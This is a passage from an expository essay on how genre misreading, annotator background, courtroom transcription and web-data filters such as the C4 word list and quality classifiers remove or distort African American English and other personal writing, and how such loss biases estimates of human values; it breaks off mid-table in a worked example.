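Quora's labels can mark a question as insincere because of its genre. Readers can mistake the genre of other writing too. They may take a performance, such as a violent song lyric, for a confession and attribute values to the writer that the writer doesn't hold. They may also dismiss sincere testimony as a pose or as nonsense, and so overlook values that the writer does hold.

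Suppose a community produces 100 sincere statements, 10 of which approve of revenge. If an analyst also counts 20 revenge songs as sincere, the share approving of revenge rises from 10 to 25 per cent (30 of 120). If the analyst instead discards 20 of the 90 statements that don't approve of revenge, the share rises only to 12.5 per cent (10 of 80). But somebody checking the collection could find the first mistake, because the songs are still there, whereas the discarded statements are gone.

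Most of the good evidence on these mistakes comes from tests of people, so it applies to classifiers only through the labels people supply.

### The same lyrics labelled rap or country

American prosecutors have used defendants' rap lyrics as evidence in criminal trials, mostly against aspiring performers, and presented the lyrics as autobiography. Dunbar, Kubrin and Scurich (2016), in *The Threatening Nature of “Rap” Music*, tested whether a genre label changes how people read a lyric. In their first experiment, 126 Americans recruited online read a verse whose singer shoots a deputy and flees. The verse came from a 1960 folk song by the Kingston Trio, but the researchers randomly told readers that it was either rap or country. Readers then rated their agreement with 14 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Three of the statements measured how literally they took the lyrics: whether the events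 came from real life, whether the writer was bragging about them, and whether he had made them up.

The second experiment used a fight scene from Johnny Cash's "A Boy Named Sue". In a separate pre-test, 7 of 35 people guessed that these lyrics were rap and 12 guessed country, so people didn't strongly associate the wording with either genre. In the third experiment, which used the Kingston Trio's verse again, a new group saw no genre label, and readers learned whether the songwriter was black or white. The table gives the effect of the rap label in standard deviations.

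| Experiment | Participants | Lyrics seemed more literal | Overall reaction more negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Kingston Trio | 126 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 2: Johnny Cash | 244 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 3: Kingston Trio, with songwriter's race | 325 | No significant effect | 0.31 |

The rap label made people like the lyrics less in all three experiments, but the evidence that it made them take the lyrics literally is weaker. The first experiment's result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047), and the third did not reproduce it with the same verse, despite having over 100 readers per label compared with about 63 in the first. In the second experiment, readers who thought they were reading rap gave an average literality score of 4.81, compared with 4.31 in the country group. They were less inclined to treat the song as invention, but their average was still slightly below the neutral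 point of 5, so they did not generally take it for a confession.

In the third experiment, readers given no genre label reacted much like those who believed the song was country. The rap label therefore seems to have counted against the violent lyrics, rather than the country label excusing them. The songwriter's race made no detectable difference. Even if annotators can't see an author's race, knowing that a post comes from a hip-hop forum could still influence their labels.

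Hiding the forum's name may not help either, because readers can often recognise rap by its wording. PsyPost describes a later experiment in which more than 80 per cent of participants identified rap lyrics as rap, even when the researchers had labelled them pop or heavy metal. Participants with more favourable views of rap judged the supposed writer's character less harshly.

*Rap Lyrics as Evidence* gives a reason not to read lyrics literally. Performers share stock phrases and topics, which their audiences recognise as genre conventions. Such formulas have a long history in the blues and also occur in country music. A listener who knows the convention can discount a boast about a shooting, as most people discount an outlaw ballad. However, songwriters often mean what they write about poverty, loyalty or the police, so discarding every lyric would lose real convictions, as discarding all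 signifying would.

### Posts from Chicago read by locals and outsiders

Lyrics are harder to recognise when someone posts a line without saying where it comes from. For *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion* (2018), Frey, Patton and colleagues hired two young men who had left gangs in Chicago, one Black and one Latino, to interpret tweets by young people with apparent gang connections. The men explained 185 tweets. Social work students then learned from their notes and labelled more tweets, which the researchers used to train a classifier to sort tweets into aggression, loss (such as grief) and everything else.

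One tweet containing the words "aint kill yo mans" looked like a denial of involvement in a real death. The two men recognised it as a lyric by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk. Frey and colleagues say that many posts would have been mislabelled without this kind of knowledge, but they give no error rate.

Local knowledge could also reveal a value that outsiders would miss. One of the men read another tweet as advice that people caught committing a crime should not inform on others, because they will eventually be released and face the consequences. The tweet didn't mention a crime, but he inferred that it was about one, and he concluded from an emoji that the writer was speaking from experience. A program that missed the reference would also miss the statement about how people ought to behave.

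In other cases the hidden meaning was hostile. A user who wrote "Jay Smokin" seemed to mean marijuana, but Jay was a rival whom the user had allegedly killed, and giving the drug his name was both an insult and a boast. The same tweet mourned a friend whom the police had shot, so neither "sincere" nor "performance" would describe all of it.

*Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019) measured how often locals and outsiders disagreed. Two African American Chicagoans and two social work students, one African American and one white, labelled 1,851 tweets that contained pictures. The outsiders saw much less aggression than the locals did, although one might expect them to mistake more posing for aggression.

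| | Saw aggression |
|---|---|
| Student 1 | 2.9% |
| Student 2 | 4.8% |
| At least one student | 6.7% |
| Local reader 1 | 13.4% |
| Local reader 2 | 20.3% |
| At least one local reader | 23.6% |

The published figures imply that the locals saw aggression in about 330 tweets where neither student did, and that the reverse happened in about 20. Hand gestures explain part of the gap. The two groups disagreed on 19 per cent of all the tweets, but on 42 per cent of the 572 that showed a hand gesture. The locals could tell "throwing up" a gang's sign, which shows affiliation, from "throwing down" the sign, which shows disrespect. The groups agreed more about loss, with a correlation of 0.84 between their labels, compared with 0.38 for aggression.

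The locals were not necessarily right each time. The researchers gave them no definition of aggression, because they wanted to learn how the locals understood it, and the locals disagreed with each other on 13 per cent of the tweets. Patton and colleagues suggest that the locals may have preferred to flag too much, since missing a threat could lead to the death of someone they knew, and that the students may have been wary of reinforcing stereotypes. The students had also spent weeks learning about the neighbourhoods, so a typical crowdworker might make different mistakes.

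One published statistic seems to show the opposite pattern, with the students seeing aggression more often than the locals in 13 tweets containing a spelling of the n-word. But the minus sign in this entry may be a misprint, because the paper's text says the locals tended to see more aggression whatever a tweet contained.

The Chicago results make it risky to correct outsiders' labels on the assumption that outsiders always exaggerate hostility. Annotators in the AAE toxicity experiments called fewer tweets offensive once they knew the dialect, but in Chicago, people with local knowledge found more aggression, much of it in pictures, which a text classifier does not process.

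### Testimony misheard or disbelieved

Courts rely on written records of speech, and collections of text often contain transcripts and subtitles. In *Testifying While Black*, Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019) tested how accurately court reporters in Philadelphia transcribe AAE. According to Jones and Kalbfeld's online summary, 27 reporters took part, a third of the city's official pool. Each heard native speakers' recordings of 83 sentences taken from real speech. Most of the sentences had distinctive grammar, such as habitual "be" or a missing copula. The reporters heard each sentence twice, wrote it down and then paraphrased it in "classroom English".

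The reporters' certification required 95 per cent accuracy. In the experiment they got 82.9 per cent of the words right and transcribed 59.5 per cent of the sentences without error. In 31 per cent of cases, their mistakes changed who did something, or what, when or where it happened. They paraphrased only a third of the sentences correctly. (The summary also puts the failures at 77 per cent, which doesn't fit, but King and Rickford (2023), in *Language on Trial*, also give the one-third figure.)

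One reporter mistranscribed "he don't be in that neighborhood" as "We going to be in this neighborhood", a plausible sentence that a later reader would have no reason to doubt. "He don't eat meat", which might record a moral choice, became "He's bindling me". A quality filter could discard that from a text collection as garbled, and the record of that choice would be lost.

The experiment probably doesn't give the error rate for ordinary testimony. The sentences came one at a time without context, and the researchers chose many of them for their grammar, both of which made the task harder, but the reporters said the sound was better than in court. The summary compares their accuracy with the certification standard, which is based mainly on the speech of lawyers and judges. It mentions no matching sentences in standard English, so it is hard to say how much of the error came from the dialect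 itself. Black reporters did not do significantly better than white ones, which again suggests that race is a poor guide to who understands AAE.

Transcription can also change how certain a witness seems. Rickford and King (2016), in *Language and Linguistics on Trial*, recount an Australian case in which an Aboriginal witness referred to "Charcoal Jack, properly his father". In the witness's variety of English, "properly" meant that Jack was the biological father. The official transcript had "probably", which made the witness sound unsure.

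In a British police interview, a Jamaican Creole speaker said he fell to the ground when he heard shots ("mi drap a groun"). The transcript recorded this as "I drop the gun", which made a witness's account read like an admission. An interpreter who knew Jamaican Creole checked the recording and caught the mistake.

Accurate transcription doesn't guarantee that people will believe a speaker. Rachel Jeantel, a 19-year-old speaker of AAE, was the main prosecution witness at the 2013 trial of George Zimmerman for killing her friend Trayvon Martin in Florida. She had been on the phone with Martin until moments before his death, and she testified for nearly six hours. The jury deliberated for more than 16 hours and acquitted Zimmerman. One juror later called Jeantel "hard to understand" and "not credible", and another reported that nobody mentioned her during the deliberations.

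Rickford and King show that Jeantel's speech followed the regular grammar of AAE, and they argue that unfamiliarity with the dialect and prejudice helped lead the jury to disregard her evidence. Courtroom rules made misunderstandings harder to correct. King and Rickford quote an exchange in which a juror asked whether Jeantel had said "again" or "still", and the judge replied that jurors could not ask questions. They acknowledge that many other things may have influenced the verdict, including the choice of charge. A single trial can't isolate the effect of dialect, but a 2019 study they cite, by Courtney Kurinec and Charles Weaver, offers better evidence. Jurors in that study found defendants and defence witnesses who spoke AAE less credible than speakers of general American English, and returned more guilty verdicts.

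Some of this evidence carries over to people who label written text. An annotator can't hear an accent, but can still misunderstand unfamiliar grammar or distrust someone who uses it. Like a juror, an annotator can't ask the author what a phrase meant. The error rates don't carry over, because reading a post is a different task from following speech. Jones's experiment and the accounts of the trial where Jeantel testified also didn't measure whether listeners thought anyone was performing. Jurors who call a witness "not credible" may think she is lying, confused or mistaken. A sincerity label based on the question "Do you believe this author?" would combine these judgements, even though a person can be sincere and wrong.

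### Genre and satire classifiers

The Corpus of Online Registers of English, which Jesse Egbert, Douglas Biber and Mark Davies described in 2015, is one of the main collections for training English genre classifiers. Four crowdworkers sorted each of its almost 50,000 web pages into categories such as news report, personal blog, sermon or song lyrics. A classifier trained on these labels may associate rhyme, repetition and slang with lyrics, and long noun phrases with encyclopaedia articles.

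The pages came from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. None came from India, Nigeria or Jamaica, and the labels don't record whether an American page was in AAE. A classifier might therefore misclassify a rhythmic testimony in AAE as a lyric, or a Nigerian sermon as a story, without its developers noticing.

Researchers have since tested whether classifiers trained on the English pages can sort Finnish, French and Swedish ones. But no published test appears to compare a genre classifier's error rates on standard English with those on AAE, Indian English or another community variety, so the size and direction of any dialect bias are unknown.

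Satire detectors are usually trained on an even narrower range of texts. For *Fake News or Truth?* (2016), Victoria Rubin and colleagues collected 360 news articles, with satirical ones from *The Onion* and *The Beaverton* and genuine ones from *The New York Times* and the *Toronto Star*. Their classifier, which used features including absurdity, grammar and punctuation, achieved 90 per cent precision and 84 per cent recall, but all four publications are North American and professionally edited.

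Labelling by publication counts every article in *The Onion* as satire. This takes little effort and is mostly accurate, but a classifier can succeed by recognising the house style. Robert McHardy, Heike Adel and Roman Klinger examined this problem with German news in *Adversarial Training for Satire Detection* (2019) and trained a model to rely less on clues to the publication. If a classifier has learned house style, its score for a community newsletter or a joke between friends may have little to do with satire. The usual tests don't show whether it mistakes earnest writing in another variety of English for satire, or takes that variety's satire literally.

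The irony labels from several countries record only what readers perceived in short exchanges. They can't replace a test in which writers from different communities say which of their own longer texts were satire, fiction or personal testimony.

### Lies about moral opinions

Research on deception comes closer to the question of whether writers mean what they say. In *Cross-cultural Deception Detection* (2014), Verónica Pérez-Rosas and Rada Mihalcea asked people from the United States, India and Mexico to write about abortion, the death penalty and a best friend. On the first two topics, each person gave their real opinion and then argued the opposite as if they believed it. For the third, they described their best friend and then described someone they disliked as if that person were a best friend too. The Americans and Indians wrote in English, and the Mexicans in Spanish.

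The true statements about abortion and the death penalty are sincere statements of their writers' values, and the writers supplied the labels. Few other collections have both advantages. Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea trained classifiers on one culture's statements and tested them on another's, using translation or word categories that the languages share. The classifiers were right about 60 to 70 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Wording evidently carries some information about sincerity across cultures, but too little for a filter. If a classifier with 65 per cent accuracy misjudged sincere and insincere statements at the same rate, it would discard 35 of every 100 sincere ones.

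The experiment doesn't show that such a filter would treat any one culture unfairly, since accuracy again combines both kinds of error. Comparisons with Mexico also mix the effects of culture and language. Participants were assigned to lie and faced no penalty if caught, and people who deceive for their own ends may write differently.

Katerina Papantoniou and colleagues (2021) extended the comparison to eleven collections in five languages, from six countries. They found signs that some clues to deception, especially pronouns and expressions of feeling, vary with culture, and concluded that a single method could not work for all cultures and languages. A rule based on lies told by Americans might therefore misclassify honest writing from elsewhere. The collections also differed in topic and in how researchers obtained the lies, so it is hard to attribute the differences to culture alone.

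Detectors of machine-written text could serve as another sincerity filter, because a team may want to exclude passages that no person wrote to express a belief. Many early detectors relied on how easily a language model could predict the next word, and people writing in a second language often choose more predictable words. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased against Non-Native English Writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and found an average false-positive rate of 61 per cent. The detectors rarely flagged essays by American schoolchildren. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the rate fell to about 12 per cent, which suggests that predictable wording caused the errors. Yang Jiang and colleagues (2024), at the testing organisation ETS, trained detectors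 on a much larger set of essays from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study. These detectors were almost perfectly accurate and showed no bias against non-native writers. Developers can therefore avoid this bias when they have suitable examples, but a web filter has to judge many kinds of writing for which nobody has collected them.

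## What filters remove from web text

Researchers have most closely studied the web filters that prepare training text for language models. A typical pipeline keeps pages that a program recognises as English, discards those containing listed words, and then removes pages that score high for toxicity or low for quality. Developers built these filters to make models more capable and less offensive, but anyone who uses the filtered text to infer what people value sees only what the filters kept. One word list removed 42 per cent of the pages identified as AAE and only 6 per cent of those identified as white-aligned. Many of those dialect labels were probably wrong, so the true removal rates are uncertain. The studies also do not measure whether the removed text was sincere.

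### English mistaken for another language

Most pipelines begin by discarding pages in other languages, but the programs that do this can misclassify dialect. In *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017), Blodgett and O'Connor reported that a popular tool, langid.py, classified the tweet "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" as Danish with more than 99.9 per cent confidence. In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016), Blodgett, Green and O'Connor found that langid.py classified 13.2 per cent of AAE-like tweets as non-English, compared with 7.6 per cent of white-aligned ones. Nearly all the rejected tweets they checked were in English.

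The language of a longer message is easier to identify, and the two groups' tweets differ in length. In their 2017 study, Blodgett and O'Connor therefore ran four tools on a total of 20,000 tweets and compared tweets of similar length. The table shows the share of tweets each tool recognised as English.

| Tool | AAE-like, up to 5 words | White-aligned, up to 5 words | AAE-like, over 15 words | White-aligned, over 15 words |
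|---|---|---|---|---|
| langid.py | 68.0% | 70.8% | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| IBM Watson | 62.8% | 77.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |
| Microsoft Azure | 87.6% | 94.2% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Twitter's own | 54.0% | 73.7% | 98.5% | 95.1% |

Someone who used Twitter's tool to collect opinions would under-represent very short AAE-like tweets by 27 per cent relative to white-aligned ones. About 42 per cent of the AAE-like tweets were that short, as are many proverbs and one-line judgements. Most web pages are much longer, so the gap there should be a few percentage points at most. However, some pipelines set a stricter standard than this test did. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), which developers used to train the language model T5, includes only pages that langdetect rated as English with a probability of at least 0.99. No one appears to have published a test of how many AAE pages fail that standard.

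Language identification also disadvantages English pages from some parts of the world. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites whose creators describe themselves on an "about" page. They extracted each creator's interests, occupation and country where possible, then ran ten common filters on another page from the same site. When they removed the roughly 5 per cent of pages that the language identifier CLD2 rated least English, pages from Eastern Asia were 2.4 times as likely to be removed as those from Northern Europe. All four language identifiers they tested gave Asian sites the lowest scores, even after they accounted for topic and page length.

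Some of these pages were entirely in English but contained unfamiliar names of people, places or products. Others mixed languages or included a translation, so their low scores were partly correct, but removing them also discards their English text. Lucy and colleagues grouped the sites by region and did not identify dialects, so the results don't isolate Indian English. They had already excluded pages that another language identifier scored 0.5 or below, which may have hidden the worst errors.

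### How one word removes a page

C4 comes from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reconstructed its filters and compared the collection before and after applying the word list. Other rules had already discarded lines without closing punctuation and documents with fewer than five sentences. Together with further cleaning, they reduced 1.1 billion English documents to 395 million. These rules removed far more text than the word list did and probably affect informal writing most, but nobody seems to have measured their effect by dialect.

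The word list used to filter C4 was originally meant to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions, and is the same list that Stranisci and colleagues tested under the name Shutterstock. The filter removed any document that contained even one listed word. Because the list includes "sex" and "porn", it would remove both a sermon against sex before marriage and an essay defending it. The filter removed 30 million documents and left 365 million. Longer documents are more likely to contain a listed word, and the published totals imply that the removed documents averaged about 1,400 words and punctuation marks, compared with about 430 for those that remained.

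Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, containing 31 per cent of the documents, were mainly sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law or politics. The list clearly removed much more than pornography, although the non-sexual clusters could still contain abuse.

To compare dialects, the researchers used the Blodgett detector to assign each document to the most probable of four kinds of English.

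| Kind of English assigned | Share of documents removed by the word list |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |

After filtering, the detector assigned 97.8 per cent of C4 to white-aligned English and 0.07 per cent to AAE.

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) later counted AAE documents in both versions of the collection. There were 447,032 before the word-list filter was applied and 280,604 after, a loss of 37 per cent, while the whole collection lost just under 8 per cent. This roughly reproduces the earlier result, but it is not independent evidence, because both teams used the same text and detector.

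### Testing the dialect detector on web pages

Deas and colleagues also had three native speakers with training in linguistics or computational linguistics read 1,054 of the detected documents to check whether they contained any AAE.

| Detector's probability of AAE | Documents in C4 | Share in which native speakers found AAE features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
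| 0.7–0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| Over 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

The detector was right less often when it was more confident. Many of the false detections were lists of search terms and names of musicians such as Lil Wayne. A page that consists almost entirely of such names can score very high, whereas real AAE text also contains many ordinary English words. Some detected documents were in varieties other than AAE, including a Hawai'i Creole passage with the words "we no mo husban".

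About 42 per cent contained AAE when each row is weighted by its number of documents. That figure covers only about a fifth of the detected documents in C4. The native speakers didn't check any of the rest, in which AAE was the most probable of the four kinds of English but had a probability below 0.5.

False detections could distort the comparison of removal rates. If *c* is the share of detected documents that really contain AAE, *r*ₐ the share of those that the list removed, and *r*_f the share of false detections that it removed, then

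$$0.37 = c\,r_a + (1-c)\,r_f$$

Suppose that *c* is 0.42 throughout. The list could then have removed 8 per cent of real AAE, the same as the general rate, if it removed 58 per cent of the false detections. This is possible because pages stuffed with search terms may well contain listed words.

Two other results from Deas and colleagues make it unlikely. The native speakers recognised AAE more often in the removed documents than in those that remained. A separate program, which looks for 17 grammatical constructions such as habitual "be" and a missing copula, found all of them less often in the detected documents after the word list was applied. Both results imply that the list removed documents with AAE features at a higher rate than the other detected documents. If the sample was representative, the list therefore removed more than 37 per cent of the detected documents that really contained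 AAE.

Song lyrics do not explain the loss either. Nearly 15 per cent of the detected documents shared a run of eight tokens (words or parts of words) with a large collection of hip hop lyrics before the word list was applied, and 12 per cent did so afterwards. These shares imply that the list removed about half of the documents that overlapped with lyrics and about 35 per cent of the others, which is still more than four times the share removed from the whole collection of web text.

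A more serious problem is that the detector and the word list respond to some of the same words. The list contains the form of the n-word ending in "-a", which is also strongly associated with AAE on Twitter. A page that uses it is more likely to count as AAE and certain to be removed. An AAE page without such words is more likely to survive, but also more likely to count as white-aligned and so drop out of the comparison. Nobody has checked how often this happens. If one in a thousand of C4's "white-aligned" documents contained AAE, that would be about 357,000 documents, more than the detector classified as AAE in all of C4. The 37 per cent figure may therefore be about right for pages full of words typical of AAE on Twitter, but too high for pages by AAE speakers in general.

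### Quality scores and personal writing

A page that passes the word list may still have to pass a toxicity classifier, such as the one from the Dolma collection. Deas and colleagues found that this classifier, too, scored detected AAE documents less favourably than white-aligned ones. They published the direction of the difference but no removal rates, so the large gaps in false positives on Twitter can't be assumed to apply to web pages.

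OpenAI trained the quality filter for its 2020 language model, GPT-3, to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from a random sample of Common Crawl. Texts that more closely resembled the first group were more likely to enter the training data. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) built a replica of the filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. They then compared the average scores of 968 schools with census and school data.

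Schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas received higher scores, as did larger schools. Each difference was small. For example, scores were one percentage point higher where the median home value was twice as high. When the differences are combined, the equation predicts a score about 12 points lower for a school in a wholly rural county where 10 per cent of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $125,000 than for a school of the same size and type in a wholly urban county where 60 per cent have degrees and a typical home costs $500,000. All the factors together explained only 14 per cent of the variation between schools, and the main analysis did not include race or dialect.

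The filter's treatment of opinion articles matters more for studying values. Among 10,000 of them, those with words such as "I", "we" or "you" scored about 5 points lower, after allowing for topic and length. People often use these words to state values, as in "I believe" or "you should". Articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food. Scores also rose by about 9 points with each doubling of length. The filter could therefore remove a short personal testimony and keep a long impersonal commentary on the same moral question.

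Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in quality scores between articles from factually reliable and unreliable news sources. When they scored 12,100 essays from the TOEFL test, an essay's subject predicted its quality score much better than the examiners' mark did. Essays on advertising scored far higher than those on whether it is best to travel in a group, a subject that tended to prompt personal experiences. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than prize-winning non-fiction.

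Lucy and colleagues obtained similar results with websites. They scored pages with a replica of the GPT-3 filter, removed the lowest-scoring tenth, and compared the losses by occupation. Home inspectors lost 33 per cent of their pages and estate agents 23 per cent. A filter trained only to recognise text like Wikipedia removed 20 per cent of the pages by people who called themselves "momma" and 19 per cent by those who used "mama", about twice the overall rate. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations received slightly lower quality scores. Subject matter explains much of this, since an encyclopaedia contains more about composers than about house inspections.

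However, the same study found that nearly every filter favoured pages by individuals over pages by organisations, even on the same topics. Lucy and colleagues had expected organisations' professionally edited pages to do better. The rules developed for the language model Gopher, which check such things as length and repetition, removed 25.9 per cent of individuals' pages and 28.3 per cent of organisations'. Several language identifiers also gave high scores to blogs and religious sites, which may contain many sincere value statements, but three of the quality filters were unusually likely to remove blogs. How much personal writing is lost therefore depends on which filters a team uses.

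The Gopher rules removed 30 per cent of pages from Southern Asia, 31 per cent from Eastern Asia and 26 per cent from Northern America, a modest difference. Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately and didn't measure how often the filters reject the same pages. A real pipeline applies several filters in a row, so the combined loss depends on that overlap.

### AAE in twelve training collections

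Deas and colleagues ran the dialect detector on 12 open collections to see how much African American English remains after filtering. They used samples of the four largest.

| Collection | Documents examined | Detected AAE documents | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.8 billion | 15,907 | 0.0009% |
| RedPajama | 968 million | 63,189 | 0.007% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 105 million (sample) | 11,673 | 0.01% |
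| Olmo-mix | 238 million (sample) | 317,178 | 0.02% |
| Dolmino | 165 million | 53,937 | 0.03% |
| FineWeb | 38 million (sample) | 10,470 | 0.03% |
| OpenWebText | 8 million | 2,684 | 0.03% |
| C4 | 365 million | 280,604 | 0.07% |
| The Pile | 140 million | 109,333 | 0.08% |
| RefinedWeb | 968 million | 1,143,244 | 0.12% |
| Dolma | 2.5 billion | 3,119,429 | 0.12% |
| RedPajama-v2 | 176 million (sample) | 684,099 | 0.18% |

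The counts for RedPajama-v2 and Olmo-mix imply shares of 0.39 and 0.13 per cent, which don't match the published shares. The researchers may have averaged the shares of separate files. The low figure for RedPajama is also hard to explain, since it includes C4, where the detector found more than four times as many AAE documents.

Deas and colleagues note that the share of detected AAE was lowest in FineWeb-Edu, which has some of the strictest filtering, and highest in RedPajama-v2, which has relatively little. The collections also differ in their sources, so filtering can't explain every difference between them. Comparing FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu is more informative, because a classifier that rates educational value selected the second from the first. The share of detected AAE fell to about a thirtieth, so a detected AAE document was about 30 times less likely to pass the filter than an average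 document. But many of the detected documents may have been lists of rappers' names, which an educational filter should reject.

The paper compares these shares with the make-up of the US population, which is a poor standard because many AAE speakers use standard English when they write web pages. Nobody knows what share of pages would contain AAE without filtering.

For a more direct test, Deas and colleagues ran 16 automated filters on 235,490 RedPajama-v2 documents that the detector labelled AAE and an equal number that it labelled white-aligned, each with a probability of at least 0.8. Thirteen of the filters gave the white-aligned documents better average scores. Two of the three exceptions were trained on examples that included Wikipedia, so a formal standard of quality doesn't always put the documents labelled AAE at a disadvantage.

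The 13-out-of-16 result has several limitations. In C4, native speakers found AAE in fewer than a third of the documents that the detector scored above 0.8. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the "AAE" documents in this test were not AAE, and some filters may have been rejecting junk. The white-aligned documents were also longer on average, at 785 words or tokens against 510, and some quality filters favour length. The 16 filters are not independent, since several share training examples and four come from a single system that judges different aspects of quality. Finally, the researchers compared average scores, not the shares of documents that each filter would remove at its usual threshold.

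They also tested the filters on text that is much more clearly AAE: tweets, hip hop lyrics and transcripts of conversations with AAE speakers. Eleven filters scored the transcripts above both other sources, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. Natural speech seems to do relatively well, but few such transcripts appear on the web. The test included no matching conversations in white-aligned English, so it shows how the filters treat different kinds of AAE but can't show whether they penalise AAE itself.

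### Lyrics, advertisements and imitation

The African American English (AAE) that survives filtering doesn't necessarily record what AAE speakers think. Some of the documents detected as AAE overlapped with song lyrics (12 per cent in C4), and many others came from entertainment sites. Deas and colleagues consider the lyrics estimate a minimum, because their method would miss respelled words and songs outside their collection. But some matches may not be lyrics, since a run of eight tokens may be just a common phrase.

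Native AAE speakers thought that 51 per cent of the C4 documents in which they recognised AAE features were unlikely to be by an AAE speaker. They judged that 70 per cent of these were not written by a person at all. Others came from companies using fashionable language to sell something, with lines such as "Ball out by clicking the link below", or from forum users who seemed to be exaggerating the dialect. Such advertising and imitation is poor evidence of African Americans' values.

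These are readers' impressions, which can be wrong. In an earlier study, annotators considered 21 per cent of the AAE text unnatural or unlikely to be human, although all of it was known to be written by people. Still, if 42 per cent of detected documents contain AAE and native speakers wrote about half of those, only about one in five detected documents contains AAE by a native speaker. In C4, that would be fewer than 60,000 of 365 million documents, not counting the AAE that the detector missed.

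### Reasons to filter, and pipelines in 2026

Without filters, a collection would contain far more spam, pornography and abuse, little of which helps anyone understand what people value. The C4 word list also removed many documents that misrepresent AAE. According to native speakers in Deas and colleagues' study, the list reduced the share of documents with AAE features that reinforced stereotypes of AAE or its speakers, though 24.5 per cent still did. It also reduced the share that they thought a language model should never produce, to 28.9 per cent.

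However, the annotators' agreement about stereotypes was no better than chance, so these percentages are weak support for the list. The second judgement also serves a different purpose, since a researcher can learn what someone thinks is unjust from a furious post full of swear words, even if the post may be unsuitable for a chatbot to repeat.

Filters also miss text they are meant to catch. Stranisci and colleagues ran MD-Judge, one of the guard models in their audit, on 257,210 sentences that had passed all four filters. It flagged 2,948 for toxicity or harmful representations of people. Guard models make mistakes too, but the result suggests an abusive passage can pass the filters if it contains no listed words.

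Some recent evidence suggests developers could filter less. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared standard and looser filters using small pools of Common Crawl text, and found training "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality text. If the result holds for the largest models, keeping more informal writing might reduce performance only slightly. A team studying values would still have to separate personal statements from spam.

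No public audit appears to show what a leading developer's 2026 pipeline removes by dialect. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) states that current practice effectively filters out minority dialects, but cites studies published between 2020 and 2024. Stranisci and colleagues' 2026 audit measured mentions of identity groups, not dialect, and used a 2024 web snapshot and filters that were already several years old, including the C4 list. Some developers now ask a language model to rate each page against a written definition of quality. Such a model may recognise a sermon or a joke that a word list can't. However, outsiders can't check how the leading companies' pipelines treat AAE, because the companies don't release the text they keep or discard.

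## How lost text changes an estimate of human values

The C4 word list removed 42 per cent of the pages that a dialect detector assigned to AAE. An estimate of what AAE speakers value would stay correct despite this loss if the removed pages expressed the same values in the same proportions as the rest, but even a smaller loss could distort it if they differed. No published study appears to link removal to values, so anyone estimating the error has to calculate it from assumptions or look for similar effects in language models trained on different text.

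### When removal distorts an estimate

Suppose a researcher picks one statement at random from a collection of sincere statements. Let *V* equal 1 if it affirms some value, such as a duty to look after one's parents, and 0 if it doesn't. Let *K* equal 1 if the filter keeps the statement and 0 if it removes it. Then *E*[*V*] is the true share of statements that affirm the value, *P*(*K*) is the share the filter keeps, and *E*[*V* | *K* = 1] is the share of kept statements that affirm the value. The product *KV* equals 1 only for a statement that affirms the value and survives the filter, so

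$$E[V \mid K=1] = \frac{E[KV]}{P(K)}$$

The covariance of *K* and *V* measures whether the two go together:

$$\text{Cov}(K,V) = E[KV] - P(K)\,E[V]$$

Dividing by *P*(*K*) gives the selection bias, the error that arises because the kept texts differ systematically from the removed ones:

$$E[V \mid K=1] - E[V] = \frac{\text{Cov}(K,V)}{P(K)}$$

Removing statements biases the estimate only if removal is related to the value. A filter that discards half of all statements at random leaves fewer statements but adds no bias, because the covariance between removal and the value is zero. A filter that tends to remove statements with certain spellings will under-count a value if people who use those spellings affirm it more often than others do, even if nobody intended this.

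The result also depends on what the researcher counts. A word list can remove text from both sides of an argument, as the C4 list would for arguments about sex before marriage. The balance of opinion in the remaining statements might still be right, but the subject would seem to matter less to people than it does.

Another way to write the same relation is

$$E[V \mid K=1] = E[V] \times \frac{P(K \mid V=1)}{P(K)}$$

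Filtering multiplies a value's true share by the retention rate of statements affirming it, divided by the retention rate of all statements. When a pipeline discards nearly everything, a small difference between these rates can therefore change the share substantially. According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, the DCLM-Baseline collection keeps 2.1 per cent of its original pool after deduplication and quality filtering. If a pipeline that strict kept only 1 per cent of the statements affirming some value, it would cut that value's share by about half, although the two rates differ by only about one percentage point.

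### Two communities and one filter

In an invented example, Community A has written 900,000 statements, and 40 per cent of them affirm *V*. Community B has written 100,000. Of these, 60,000 are in strong dialect and 80 per cent affirm *V*, while 40,000 are in standard English and 55 per cent affirm it. The filter removes 66 per cent of the strong-dialect statements and 6 per cent of all others. B therefore loses 42 per cent of its statements and A loses 6 per cent, which is close to the rates measured for the C4 word list.

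| | Statements | Affirm *V* | Kept | Kept and affirm *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
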